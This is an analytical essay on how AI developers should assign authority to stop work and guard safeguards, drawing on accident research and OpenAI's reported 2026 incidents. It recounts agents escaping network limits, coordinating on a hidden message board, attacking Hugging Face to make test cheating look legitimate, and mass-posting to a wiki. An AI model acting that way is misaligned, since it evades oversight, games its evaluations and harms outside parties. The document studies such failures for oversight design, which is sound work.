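The hospital and software studies support two conclusions reasonably well. Rules help more when the people who follow them find them suitable and clear, and when managers take them seriously. Reviews help more when the reviewer knows the work. Neither study is an experiment, and both measure mistakes far less serious than a catastrophe.

By the standard of Davis and colleagues' simulation, many checks on training data and network access are predictable enough for detailed rules. Interpreting a strange new behavior is too unpredictable for such rules, so a developer does better to specify who must look at the evidence, and what happens if they can't agree, than to specify the answer in advance.

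No statistical study shows that fixed limits, such as automatic stops or vetoes, prevent disasters at AI developers. The argument for them comes from cases such as *Challenger* and from Rasmussen's account of how pressure wears down safety margins. It is strongest where a mistake is irreversible and the decision-makers strongly want to proceed. A developer needs only a few such limits, and it should make them hard to waive when a decision is due while giving staff an easy way to propose changes between runs. In the *Challenger* case, a rule agreed months earlier against launching at temperatures outside the range of previous flights could have helped Thiokol's engineers.

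## Decentralization: who may decide and who may stop the work

A limit agreed on in advance works only if somebody has the authority to enforce it and uses it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert went off about twelve minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert. The company's August rule gave staff thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. If the alert was serious enough for that rule to apply, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

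Most of the delay therefore came after a person knew about the problem. One remedy is more decentralization, giving people below the top of the organization the right to decide. If the person who acknowledged the alert had been free to stop the run on their own authority, it might have ended hours earlier. But researchers who study accidents disagree about how much freedom people who operate dangerous technology should have.

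### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when pumps that fed water to the cooling system stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on the backup pipes closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure and then stuck open. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators didn't realize that cooling water was escaping. Readings from other instruments led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, and the operators could probably have handled any one of them alone.

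Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (Marais, Dulac and Leveson, 2004) defines as the potential for unfamiliar or unexpected interactions between a system's parts. The other is tight coupling, in which a fault in one part spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the assembly line as an example of a system with little complexity, because everyone can foresee the effects of a failure in the middle of the line. The entry also has a chart that places industries on the two dimensions. The table below combines some of those placements with the kind of authority that *Normal Accidents* recommends for each.

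| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing, the post office: central or local authority will do | Dams, rail transport: central authority |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research and development firms: local authority | Nuclear plants, space missions: both at once |

Complex systems need local authority because nobody at the top can foresee every combination of faults. The people at the scene must be free to investigate and experiment. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because there is no time to investigate, and a sensible local repair may make things worse elsewhere. Everyone has to carry out a prescribed response immediately. Operators at a nuclear plant must obey without hesitation and also think for themselves, and Perrow believed that no organization could train the same people to do both.

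He concluded that such systems would have accidents whatever their managers did. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He thought societies could tolerate and improve some systems, but he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. In *Normal Accidents*, a later essay in The Montreal Review, he wrote that if a system is complex and tightly coupled and has catastrophic potential, "perhaps it should not exist". The essay also mentions modularity, which he credits to the economist Herbert Simon. If engineers can divide a system into modules that fail separately, they loosen its coupling and so reduce the need for central control.

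Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that decentralizing an organization loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralizing it does the reverse. This slightly different version of Perrow's dilemma is even more discouraging than the original, because a developer that reorganizes to solve one problem would make the other worse.

### Where AI work falls on the chart

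Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgment, and any placement of AI work has to be a judgment too.

| Activity | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Complex: agents find routes and partners that nobody planned | Tight once an agent can act outside its environment, though staff can pause a run |
| Internal use | Complex: models work on the company's own code and research | Tight where many agents share the same services |
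| Hosted release | Complex: customers connect the model to tools its developer has never seen | Moderate: the developer can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Release of weights | Complex: strangers modify the model and combine it with others | The developer cannot intervene at all |

The evidence for complexity in training is good. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the attack on Hugging Face, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about. The staff thought they were running separate agents, but the agents had a connection that did not appear in any design, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

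Coupling is harder to judge, and it has probably changed. Perrow classed research and development firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled systems, and an AI laboratory of ten years ago fitted that description. One team's failed experiment hardly affected the other teams, and people could spend weeks finding out why it had failed. Once models could run code and use the internet, a fault could have effects outside the company within minutes. A laboratory may therefore have kept the loose structure that suited its earlier work while its work became more tightly coupled, and so closer to that of the nuclear plants in Perrow's classification.

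Several of OpenAI's responses in August loosened the coupling again. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This matters for Perrow's dilemma because staff have more time to think if a fault stays where it started. The changes were incomplete, as events in September showed. By November OpenAI also monitored all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

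A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but doing so may not be simple. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run in data centers around the world, which engineers build to avoid any single point of failure. This redundancy keeps a service running through a power cut, but it also makes the service harder to shut down. The article adds that the developer may not control all of the data centers.

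Published weights don't fit the chart well. The copies are loosely coupled in the sense that a fault in one user's copy doesn't affect anyone else's, but a dangerous ability is present in all of them. Perrow's dilemma is about how operators should respond to trouble, and once weights are public, no operator can respond for everyone. The developer has to make its important decisions before publication, when it usually has time for careful central review.

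### Changing who is in charge

Perrow's critics pointed out that some organizations in the high-risk corner of his chart rarely had serious accidents. *Advancing Organizational Reliability* traces this research to the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, where its author, Roberts, worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on the group's fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and at Pacific Gas and Electric, whose power grid included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

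La Porte and Consolini describe three patterns of authority in these organizations, and the same people switched between them as conditions changed. In routine work, authority followed rank and staff followed standard procedures. When the pace rose, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill. At a busy air traffic control center, for example, colleagues would gather behind the controller with the most difficult traffic, watch for conflicts and offer suggestions, and a supervisor might help without taking over. In an emergency, people went straight to roles they had rehearsed, with little discussion.

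In Burns and Stalker's terms, such an organization switches from mechanistic to organic and back, sometimes within an hour. Lawrence and Lorsch suggested that different departments of a company might need different structures. La Porte and Consolini add that a single department might need different structures at different times. This is an answer to Perrow, who assumed that an organization had to choose one structure. But switching depends on everyone recognizing which structure applies, and a team in which half the people think an emergency has begun is probably worse off than one with a single bad structure.

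*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes the crews who work on the carriers' flight decks. Most of the crew are very young and many leave within a couple of years, yet they launch and land jets seconds apart on a moving ship. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Officers may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for a mistaken call, and they often give public praise when the call was right. *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), by Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, retells the story of a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. All the planes in the air went to bases on shore until somebody found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

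In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) applies this research to AI. He lists five traits of high-reliability organizations: they are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to accept simple explanations, attentive to operations, practiced at improvising, and loosely specified in structure. As part of this loose structure, anyone can halt operations, and reports of odd events go to the whole organization in the hope of reaching the person who understands them. In the invented case of the worrying result on the evening before a release, the organic developer's team chat circulated the report well, but nobody in the chat had the power to halt the launch.

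Fire departments have a way to assign authority when nobody knows in advance who will be present. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied one department in *The Incident Command System* (2001). The first officer to arrive at a fire takes command. As more crews arrive, the commander adds roles and may hand command to someone more senior after briefing them. The system is highly formal, with standard titles and a clear hierarchy. But Bigley and Roberts found that people switched roles as the fire changed, and that whoever knew most about a particular problem could make decisions about it without any change in formal rank. Crews could also improvise within limits, but they had to keep others informed of what they were doing.

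Google's site reliability engineers based their outage procedure on incident command, so the method has already been used in software. A developer could use it for alerts like the one in September. Whoever acknowledged an alert would become the commander, with full authority to stop the run, until someone more senior explicitly took over. This would remove the interval in which several people know about a problem and each assumes somebody else is handling it. No study has tested this arrangement at an AI developer.

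Williams and Yampolskiy give the usual explanation of why this local authority does not produce chaos, which is that high-reliability organizations decentralize decisions but centralize goals. People who have learned the same priorities through years of training will tend to make the decision their superiors would have made. Aircraft carriers maintain such a culture through constant training even though their crews change quickly, so rapid hiring alone may not prevent AI developers from building one. It is less clear that an AI developer's leaders have one set of priorities to teach, since they want a model to be safe but also want it soon.

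Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how these arrangements decay. Scott Snook, who studied a friendly-fire accident, used the term "practical drift" for the way local habits slowly depart from written procedure because they are more efficient. This does little harm in calm periods, but in an emergency people suddenly have to coordinate closely and discover that their colleagues no longer follow the procedure. Regular drills would help an AI developer find such gaps and test an automatic stop before anyone needs it.

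### The trouble with learning from carriers

Marais and colleagues object that the Berkeley researchers did not study the kind of systems Perrow was worried about. Air traffic controllers deliberately loosen the coupling between planes by keeping them far apart. Aircraft carrier operations are dangerous, but crews have launched and landed planes for decades and understand the work well. If these systems are simpler or more loosely coupled than they look, their good safety records don't refute Perrow and are weak evidence about technology that nobody understands well.

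Their paper also distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but an accident can occur even when every component does so. Decisions that are each reasonable locally can also combine to cause an accident, as those of separate departments did at Zeebrugge. Marais and colleagues therefore doubt that giving more authority to people close to the work will make complex systems safer in general.

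This objection seems largely right when applied to AI. A deck crew can perhaps spot most of the dangers on its deck, but researchers often cannot explain why a model did something even after studying it for days. The objection is a much weaker argument against letting people stop the work. A sailor who sees a loose tool can call a halt without understanding jet engines, and an engineer who sees an agent sending messages to the outside world can do the same without knowing why it is sending them. Someone who wants to relax a safeguard, however, needs to know how the whole system works.

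The research also started from organizations with good records, just as Rasmussen and Vaughan started from disasters, and an organization with a good record can later fail. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its neglected equipment. La Porte and Consolini had studied the company's grid and nuclear plant, so neither disaster shows that they were wrong about those, but an organization can evidently be highly reliable in one part and reckless in another.

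The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the American nuclear arsenal, as described in *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate. Sagan had expected the arsenal's long record without an accidental detonation to support the optimists, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the signal for war instead. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them from taking off. The alarm, a safety device, nearly caused an accident. The officer prevented it because he either had the local authority to stop the planes or simply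 took it.

Dietterich takes a stricter position, arguing that people should not deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. He cites fifteen trials of face recognition by police in South Wales, which caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so over 91% of the alarms were false. A police department with time to check each alarm might cope with this error rate, but a lone officer facing someone who may be armed could not. Dietterich's condition is especially hard to meet when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer does not know which organizations will use the copies.

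### Four different rights

"Decentralization" is too broad a word for an AI developer because it covers at least four rights: the right to start work, such as a training run or a new use of a model inside the company; the right to change safeguards, for example by raising a threshold, switching off a monitor or granting an exception; the right to stop work; and the right to release a model to customers or the public. A company can give one of these rights to many people and reserve another for a few.

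How widely a company should spread a right depends partly on what happens when someone uses it by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of twenty employees has a 5% chance of wrongly using a right in a given month. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so that month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Wrongly stopping a training run would lose the company a few hours, while wrongly publishing a model's weights could not be undone.

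Spreading a right increases its benefits in the same way. If each of the twenty has a 10% chance of noticing a real danger, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Colleagues tend to share blind spots, so this result and the earlier one are too high for a real team, but spreading a right still makes it more likely that someone uses it, correctly or by mistake. When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

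| Right | Cost of using it by mistake | Sensible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Start or restart work | Moderate, if others can still stop it | A few senior people, after review |
| Change safeguards | High and often hidden | For loosening, someone outside the team; for tightening, anyone |
| Stop work | Usually low | Anyone close to the work |
| Release a model | High, and permanent for weights | A small group at the top, with an outside check |

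Stopping work is more disruptive in some cases than in others. Staff can save the state of a training run and resume it later, so there is little reason to limit who may pause one. But if they shut down a hosted model, a hospital that relies on it could lose access in the middle of the night. A developer might therefore let many people restrict one feature or customer, but let far fewer shut down the whole service.

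Someone who stops a run must also be able to keep it stopped. The right to stop a run means little if the team leader can restart it five minutes later, so restarting should require the same approval as starting. In car plants that use Toyota's methods, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader for help. If they haven't fixed the fault by the time the car reaches a set point, the line stops automatically, so the worker doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop it. OpenAI's August rule also made stopping the default, with a thirty-minute limit instead of a set point, but it relied on people to stop the work.

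Decisions about safeguards are the most dangerous to decentralize, because loosening one rarely causes trouble at once. An engineer who opens a network path to get a stalled job running may be right that the path is harmless by itself, but not know that another team opened a second one the week before. Tightening a safeguard carries much less risk, though it may slow people down, so anyone could be allowed to do it and explain afterwards.

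OpenAI has addressed the four rights in separate documents. Its September guidelines call for a safety case to start a run and let any one of several senior people refuse the run. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers safeguards and release. Under this framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. This is quite centralized, as it should be for release, but the leaders who can reject a safeguard are also responsible for the launch date.

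Other developers' policies often include a promise to halt under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such conditions among the features the policies share, along with mechanisms to hold the company accountable. A halting condition specifies when work should stop, but on September 20 the work continued even though the condition was plain enough.

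### A central switch

OpenAI's main technical answer came in November 2026. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, model output stops. A train's dead man's handle works on the same principle, applying the brakes when the driver lets go.

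Halting a run in 35 seconds is a large improvement on ending it by hand, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. Under its August rules, OpenAI allowed thirty minutes for an alert to go out and another thirty for staff to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took that long, an hour would pass before the decision, and the halt itself would add about 1%. OpenAI could therefore save the most time by deciding faster. An automatic trigger can help when the danger is easy to define, such as a connection to the internet. When the danger is harder to define, the company has to rely on people who feel free to act.

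A central system can give many people the authority to stop work. An aircraft carrier has one flight deck and one set of machinery, and anyone on the deck can suspend operations. An AI developer could likewise build a single halt system, let hundreds of employees use it, and record who did so and why. Dietterich would go further and let AI systems monitor the human organization for signs of overconfidence or complacency, and halt operations when they find them. This would give the right to stop work to something with no career to protect, but it would also require developers to trust an AI system's judgment when an AI system is what they are worried about.

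Perrow would probably have been wary of Control Room. It creates a new connection between all the research jobs it touches, and a fault in it could have effects its designers did not foresee. Stopping output when the system fails is the right choice, because most such faults then cause only lost time. But if the system breaks down often and idles thousands of expensive processors each time, managers will want to soften the rule, which is the kind of slow retreat Rasmussen described.

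Politicians have also begun to argue over who should have the power to stop a dangerous AI system. The Next Web reports that a bill introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down such a system. A competing proposal by Senator John Kennedy would leave that power with the companies. A government official has no launch to protect but is too far from the work to respond to an alert within minutes, so an official's power could add to an engineer's but could hardly replace it. On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to test it regularly. OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later, which is a good reason for regular testing.

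### Where safety staff should sit

Rights are of little use to people who would risk too much by using them, and that risk depends partly on whom they work for. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Safety staff attended the meetings but hardly spoke. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff depended for their funding on the programs they were supposed to oversee.

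The board called for an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers. Before the *Challenger* disaster, the shuttle program had granted its own waivers for a joint it knew was unreliable. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In terms of the four rights, the board wanted to take the right to change safeguards away from the people with a deadline, and to add an independent check on the decision to launch.

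Jonas Schuett made a related proposal for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), using a model that banks had followed for years. The research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk and compliance are the second, and they advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors are the third, and they report to the board on whether the rest of the system works. The model helps only if somebody in each line has the standing to object. Many banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, and a British parliamentary commission later said that the model seemed to have encouraged "a wholly misplaced sense of security".

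In July 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, newly titled vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. The specialists who, in Schuett's scheme, are supposed to challenge the research teams now share a boss with them.

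The merger may well improve what OpenAI's safety staff know but make it harder for them to say no. The case for it is serious, because most of the company's trouble that summer began in training and testing, and a separate safety department that sees a model shortly before release would have noticed it too late. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can change how they train it. An organic structure has the same advantage, since information reaches those who can use it. But NASA's safety staff were also close to the work. They sat in the meetings and heard the engineers' concerns, and they had too little independence to do anything about them.

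The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays the report and OpenAI's denial of August 18, which said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team oversaw all of them any more, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

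Dividing risks by subject works best when the risks stay separate. The attack on Hugging Face combined hacking skill with coordination among agents, and coordination doesn't clearly belong to any of the three subjects OpenAI named. Perrow's theory predicts trouble in such gaps. One executive may be able to cover them if the leaders talk to one another often, but she would also have to run the department. The slow response in September came within three months of both changes, but that timing is not evidence that either change caused it.

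OpenAI has a check outside its management in the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and has the authority to halt a release. Fortune (2025) reports that California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to let OpenAI adopt a new business structure, so the company cannot easily abolish it. A board committee is well placed to judge a release, which can wait a week, but it is too slow for an alert that someone must deal with in half an hour. It also relies mostly on what the staff choose to tell it.

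A developer could place most of its safety staff inside research teams, where they would learn of problems early, and give the sole right to loosen a safeguard to a small office with its own budget and no launch date to meet. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group differs from this design. It can only make recommendations, and since its members lead other parts of the company, some of them probably have their own launch dates to meet.

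## Startups and the laboratories that grew out of them

A company with thousands of employees can afford a small office dedicated to protecting its safeguards, but a startup with fifteen can't. Research on young technology firms suggests that they benefit from a more mechanistic structure, at least commercially. By Burns and Stalker's reasoning, a young firm in a fast-changing field should instead do best with an organic structure, and so shouldn't want such an office even if it could afford one.

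### Why new firms may need more structure

Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, studied new internet ventures between 1996 and 2001, which included both the dot-com boom and the crash. Ventures whose founding teams had more formal and specialized roles, and whose staff included a larger share of administrators, outperformed ventures with more organic structures. The internet sector was highly turbulent, and Burns and Stalker's theory predicts that organic structures perform better in such conditions.

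The explanation builds on an argument that the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made in 1965. New organizations fail more often than old ones partly because their members have to invent their jobs while doing them, often among people they hardly know. An established firm can loosen its structure because everyone already knows roughly who does what, but people in a new firm waste time working that out.

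This fits the simulation by Davis and colleagues, in which having too few rules hurt a firm much more than having too many. Most startups probably have too few. The amount of structure involved is also small. Three founders who agree that one handles sales and another handles engineering have formalized their roles without creating a bureaucracy.

Sine and colleagues measured how well ventures performed, and a venture can perform well while releasing something harmful. Still, their reasoning also applies to safety. In a startup where everybody is responsible for testing a model, each person can assume that someone else has done it. Naming one founder who must see the test results before a release takes little effort, and it settles in advance who is responsible, which people would otherwise argue about at the last minute.

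Choices like this may last. In the 1990s James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton interviewed the founders and managers of nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. They asked founders how they had originally expected to retain employees, choose whom to hire and control the work. Most answers fell into five models. Founders with a "commitment" model hired people who would fit the culture and relied on their attachment to the company. Those with a "star" model hired the most talented people available and let them work independently. A "bureaucracy" relied on formal procedures, and an "autocracy" relied on pay and close supervision by the boss. An "engineering" company relied on interesting work to retain employees and on peer pressure to control how they worked.

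*Building the Iron Cage* (1999) found that the founder's model helped predict how many managers and administrators a company employed years later. Companies that began with a bureaucratic model became more heavily managed than those that began with a commitment model. *Labor Pains* (2001) found that when a company changed its model, more employees left, and that this turnover hurt its later performance.

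None of these companies trained large AI models, and the researchers did not measure safety. If the pattern holds for AI startups, founders who put off safety rules until the company is big enough to need them will find the change harder than they expect. The change may also drive out some of the people who remember why the early staff worked as they did. But a company can add one firm rule about releases without changing its whole model, so the research gives it no reason to wait.

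### Good intentions and small budgets

Two studies from before the release of ChatGPT examined responsible practice at AI startups. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Aspen Hopkins and Serena Booth conducted seventeen interviews with people at startups, non-technology companies and public bodies. These organizations faced many of the same ethical problems as the largest technology companies, but with less money, no in-house research team to consult and a real chance of going out of business. The risk of going out of business creates production pressure, because a delay that would reduce a large company's quarterly earnings could leave a startup unable to pay its staff.

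James Bessen, Stephen Impink and Robert Seamans surveyed more than 200 AI startups for *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022) and found that 58% had adopted a set of ethical principles for AI. Adopting principles can take little effort, so the survey's questions about what startups had given up to follow them are more informative. Some had dropped training data or turned down business. Startups that shared data with large technology companies, or that had dealt with privacy regulation before, were more likely both to have principles and to make such sacrifices.

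Outsiders seem to have had considerable influence on what these startups did. A large partner can insist on measures that a founder would otherwise postpone, and a company that has already complied with one law has someone who knows how to comply with another. But the evidence is only correlational, and conscientious founders may also find it easier to attract large partners. Founders who answer a survey about ethics also have an obvious reason to make themselves look good. Both studies are dated, too. The startups were mainly worried about biased data and privacy, and hardly any of them could have built a model capable of breaking into another company's computer systems.

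### OpenAI at three thousand people

OpenAI began in 2015 as a small research laboratory. Calvin French-Owen, who had previously co-founded a software company, joined as an engineer in May 2024 and helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He describes his time there in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), an essay he wrote three weeks after leaving. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later, yet in many ways it still worked like a small organization.

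| Burns and Stalker's organic structure | OpenAI in French-Owen's account |
|---|---|
| Jobs change as colleagues deal with one another | Codex needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, and two from ChatGPT were ready to start the day after the team asked |
| The best-informed people take the lead | Whichever team planned to do the work usually made the technical decisions, without a central planning committee |
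| People talk sideways and across ranks | Nearly everything happened on the chat service Slack, and he received about ten emails in his entire time there |
| Knowledge may be anywhere in the network | Good ideas could come from anyone, and people became leaders mainly by having them and carrying them out |
| People are committed to the task ahead of obedience | Small groups began projects without asking permission, and teams formed around the ones that showed promise |

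OpenAI resembled Burns and Stalker's organic firm closely but not completely. Information travels freely in an organic firm, while OpenAI was so secretive that French-Owen could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and different Slack workspaces had different permissions. A company can evidently make decisions organically while restricting what its staff are allowed to know. This combination is awkward for safety because staff need to know a fair amount about other teams' work before they can tell that something odd in their own matters to someone else.

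Working without permission also led to duplication. Three or four prototypes of Codex were in circulation before the company decided to launch one, and French-Owen saw about half a dozen code libraries that did much the same job. Duplicated product work is mostly wasted effort, though competition between prototypes may produce a better product. Duplication could do more harm when teams each build their own safeguards, because some controls will be weaker than others and an agent could escape through any weak one.

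He also says that researchers mostly worked on whatever interested them, and that probably nobody worked on problems people considered boring or solved. Much safety work is boring in this sense. An organic structure is good at interesting research, such as inventing a new way to monitor a model, but it gives nobody in particular a reason to make sure that the monitor runs on every test.

Growth made this harder. As OpenAI went from 1,000 people to 3,000, the number of possible pairs of employees through which a worry might need to travel rose about ninefold, from 499,500 to about 4.5 million. At least two-thirds of the staff had been there for a year or less. Aircraft carrier crews are about as new, but they train constantly in fixed roles, while OpenAI was changing its roles as it grew. French-Owen writes that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including reporting structures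 and communication.

He still did not think that OpenAI neglected safety. He says a large number of people worked on it, more than the company's critics might lead readers to expect, and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. Most of the work he saw concerned practical risks such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Fewer people worked on risks he calls theoretical, such as models seeking power. A year later, OpenAI's agents evaded their restrictions and organized themselves to attack another company, which was much closer to the theoretical risks than to the practical ones.

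His essay is one engineer's view from the product side, and he warns that there was no single OpenAI experience. He clearly enjoyed the pace. Seventeen people built Codex in seven weeks. They worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. before the 8 a.m. launch. A worrying test result probably wouldn't have been considered carefully that night, although he doesn't mention one. He also noticed the company becoming more formal. Research had no roadmap for the next quarter when he arrived, but it had one by the time he left.

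### The Hugging Face incident

Some months before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures in response.

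OpenAI already had a formal way to raise such worries. Its revised Raising Concerns Policy, published on January 12, protects employees who report problems with AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). The two employees apparently had no trouble reaching people with power, but the answer they got was about the schedule.

The table shows what happened next, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

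| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance never became clear to the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security alert led on-call staff to agents using the message board to move through the network | They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
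| July 4–8 | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal software service | Security staff closed one hole and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 8–13 | Nobody realized that agents were attacking Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–21 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents and announced it |

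Nearly eight weeks passed between the sighting in May and the alert that exposed the attack. Perhaps the saddest part is that rebuilding the service in early July happened to wipe the message board, so the staff briefly fixed a problem that the people in charge didn't know existed. They thought they were dealing with an outage and a security hole, so they had no reason to look for what the agents had been saying to one another. OpenAI's timeline dates both the rebuilt service and the agents' new board to July 8.

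OpenAI later tested its monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The system already covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but OpenAI had not applied it to these evaluations. So the two employees were right about the gap, at least in general terms. The emails are not public, and the employees may have had other tests in mind.

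However, an alert might not have been enough. Staff received one on June 27, investigated it, found agents on a message board that should not have existed, and let the test continue. Better monitoring would have given them more information, but they would also have needed a rule requiring them to stop the test, or the confidence to stop it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' side of the incident for METR. The three investigators, one of whom came from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on the message board, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. For most, the goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

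These numbers make the company's failure to notice more striking, but they don't explain it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the work, says that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior and reasoning, not the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. Almost everything known about how the staff responded therefore comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke to reporters.

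OpenAI has been fairly frank about the incident, saying that it should never have happened and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to it. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These are ordinary mechanistic remedies, and the need for them implies that staff had been unsure on these points. OpenAI is less forthcoming about the emails. Yang (杨, 2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them, but recognizes that it must improve faster. This is a rather weak reply to two people who say they used their access to executives without result.

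### Six days, or twelve

The Hugging Face attack became public partly because the victim announced it, but another episode stayed private until outsiders found it. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received some twenty edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behavior.

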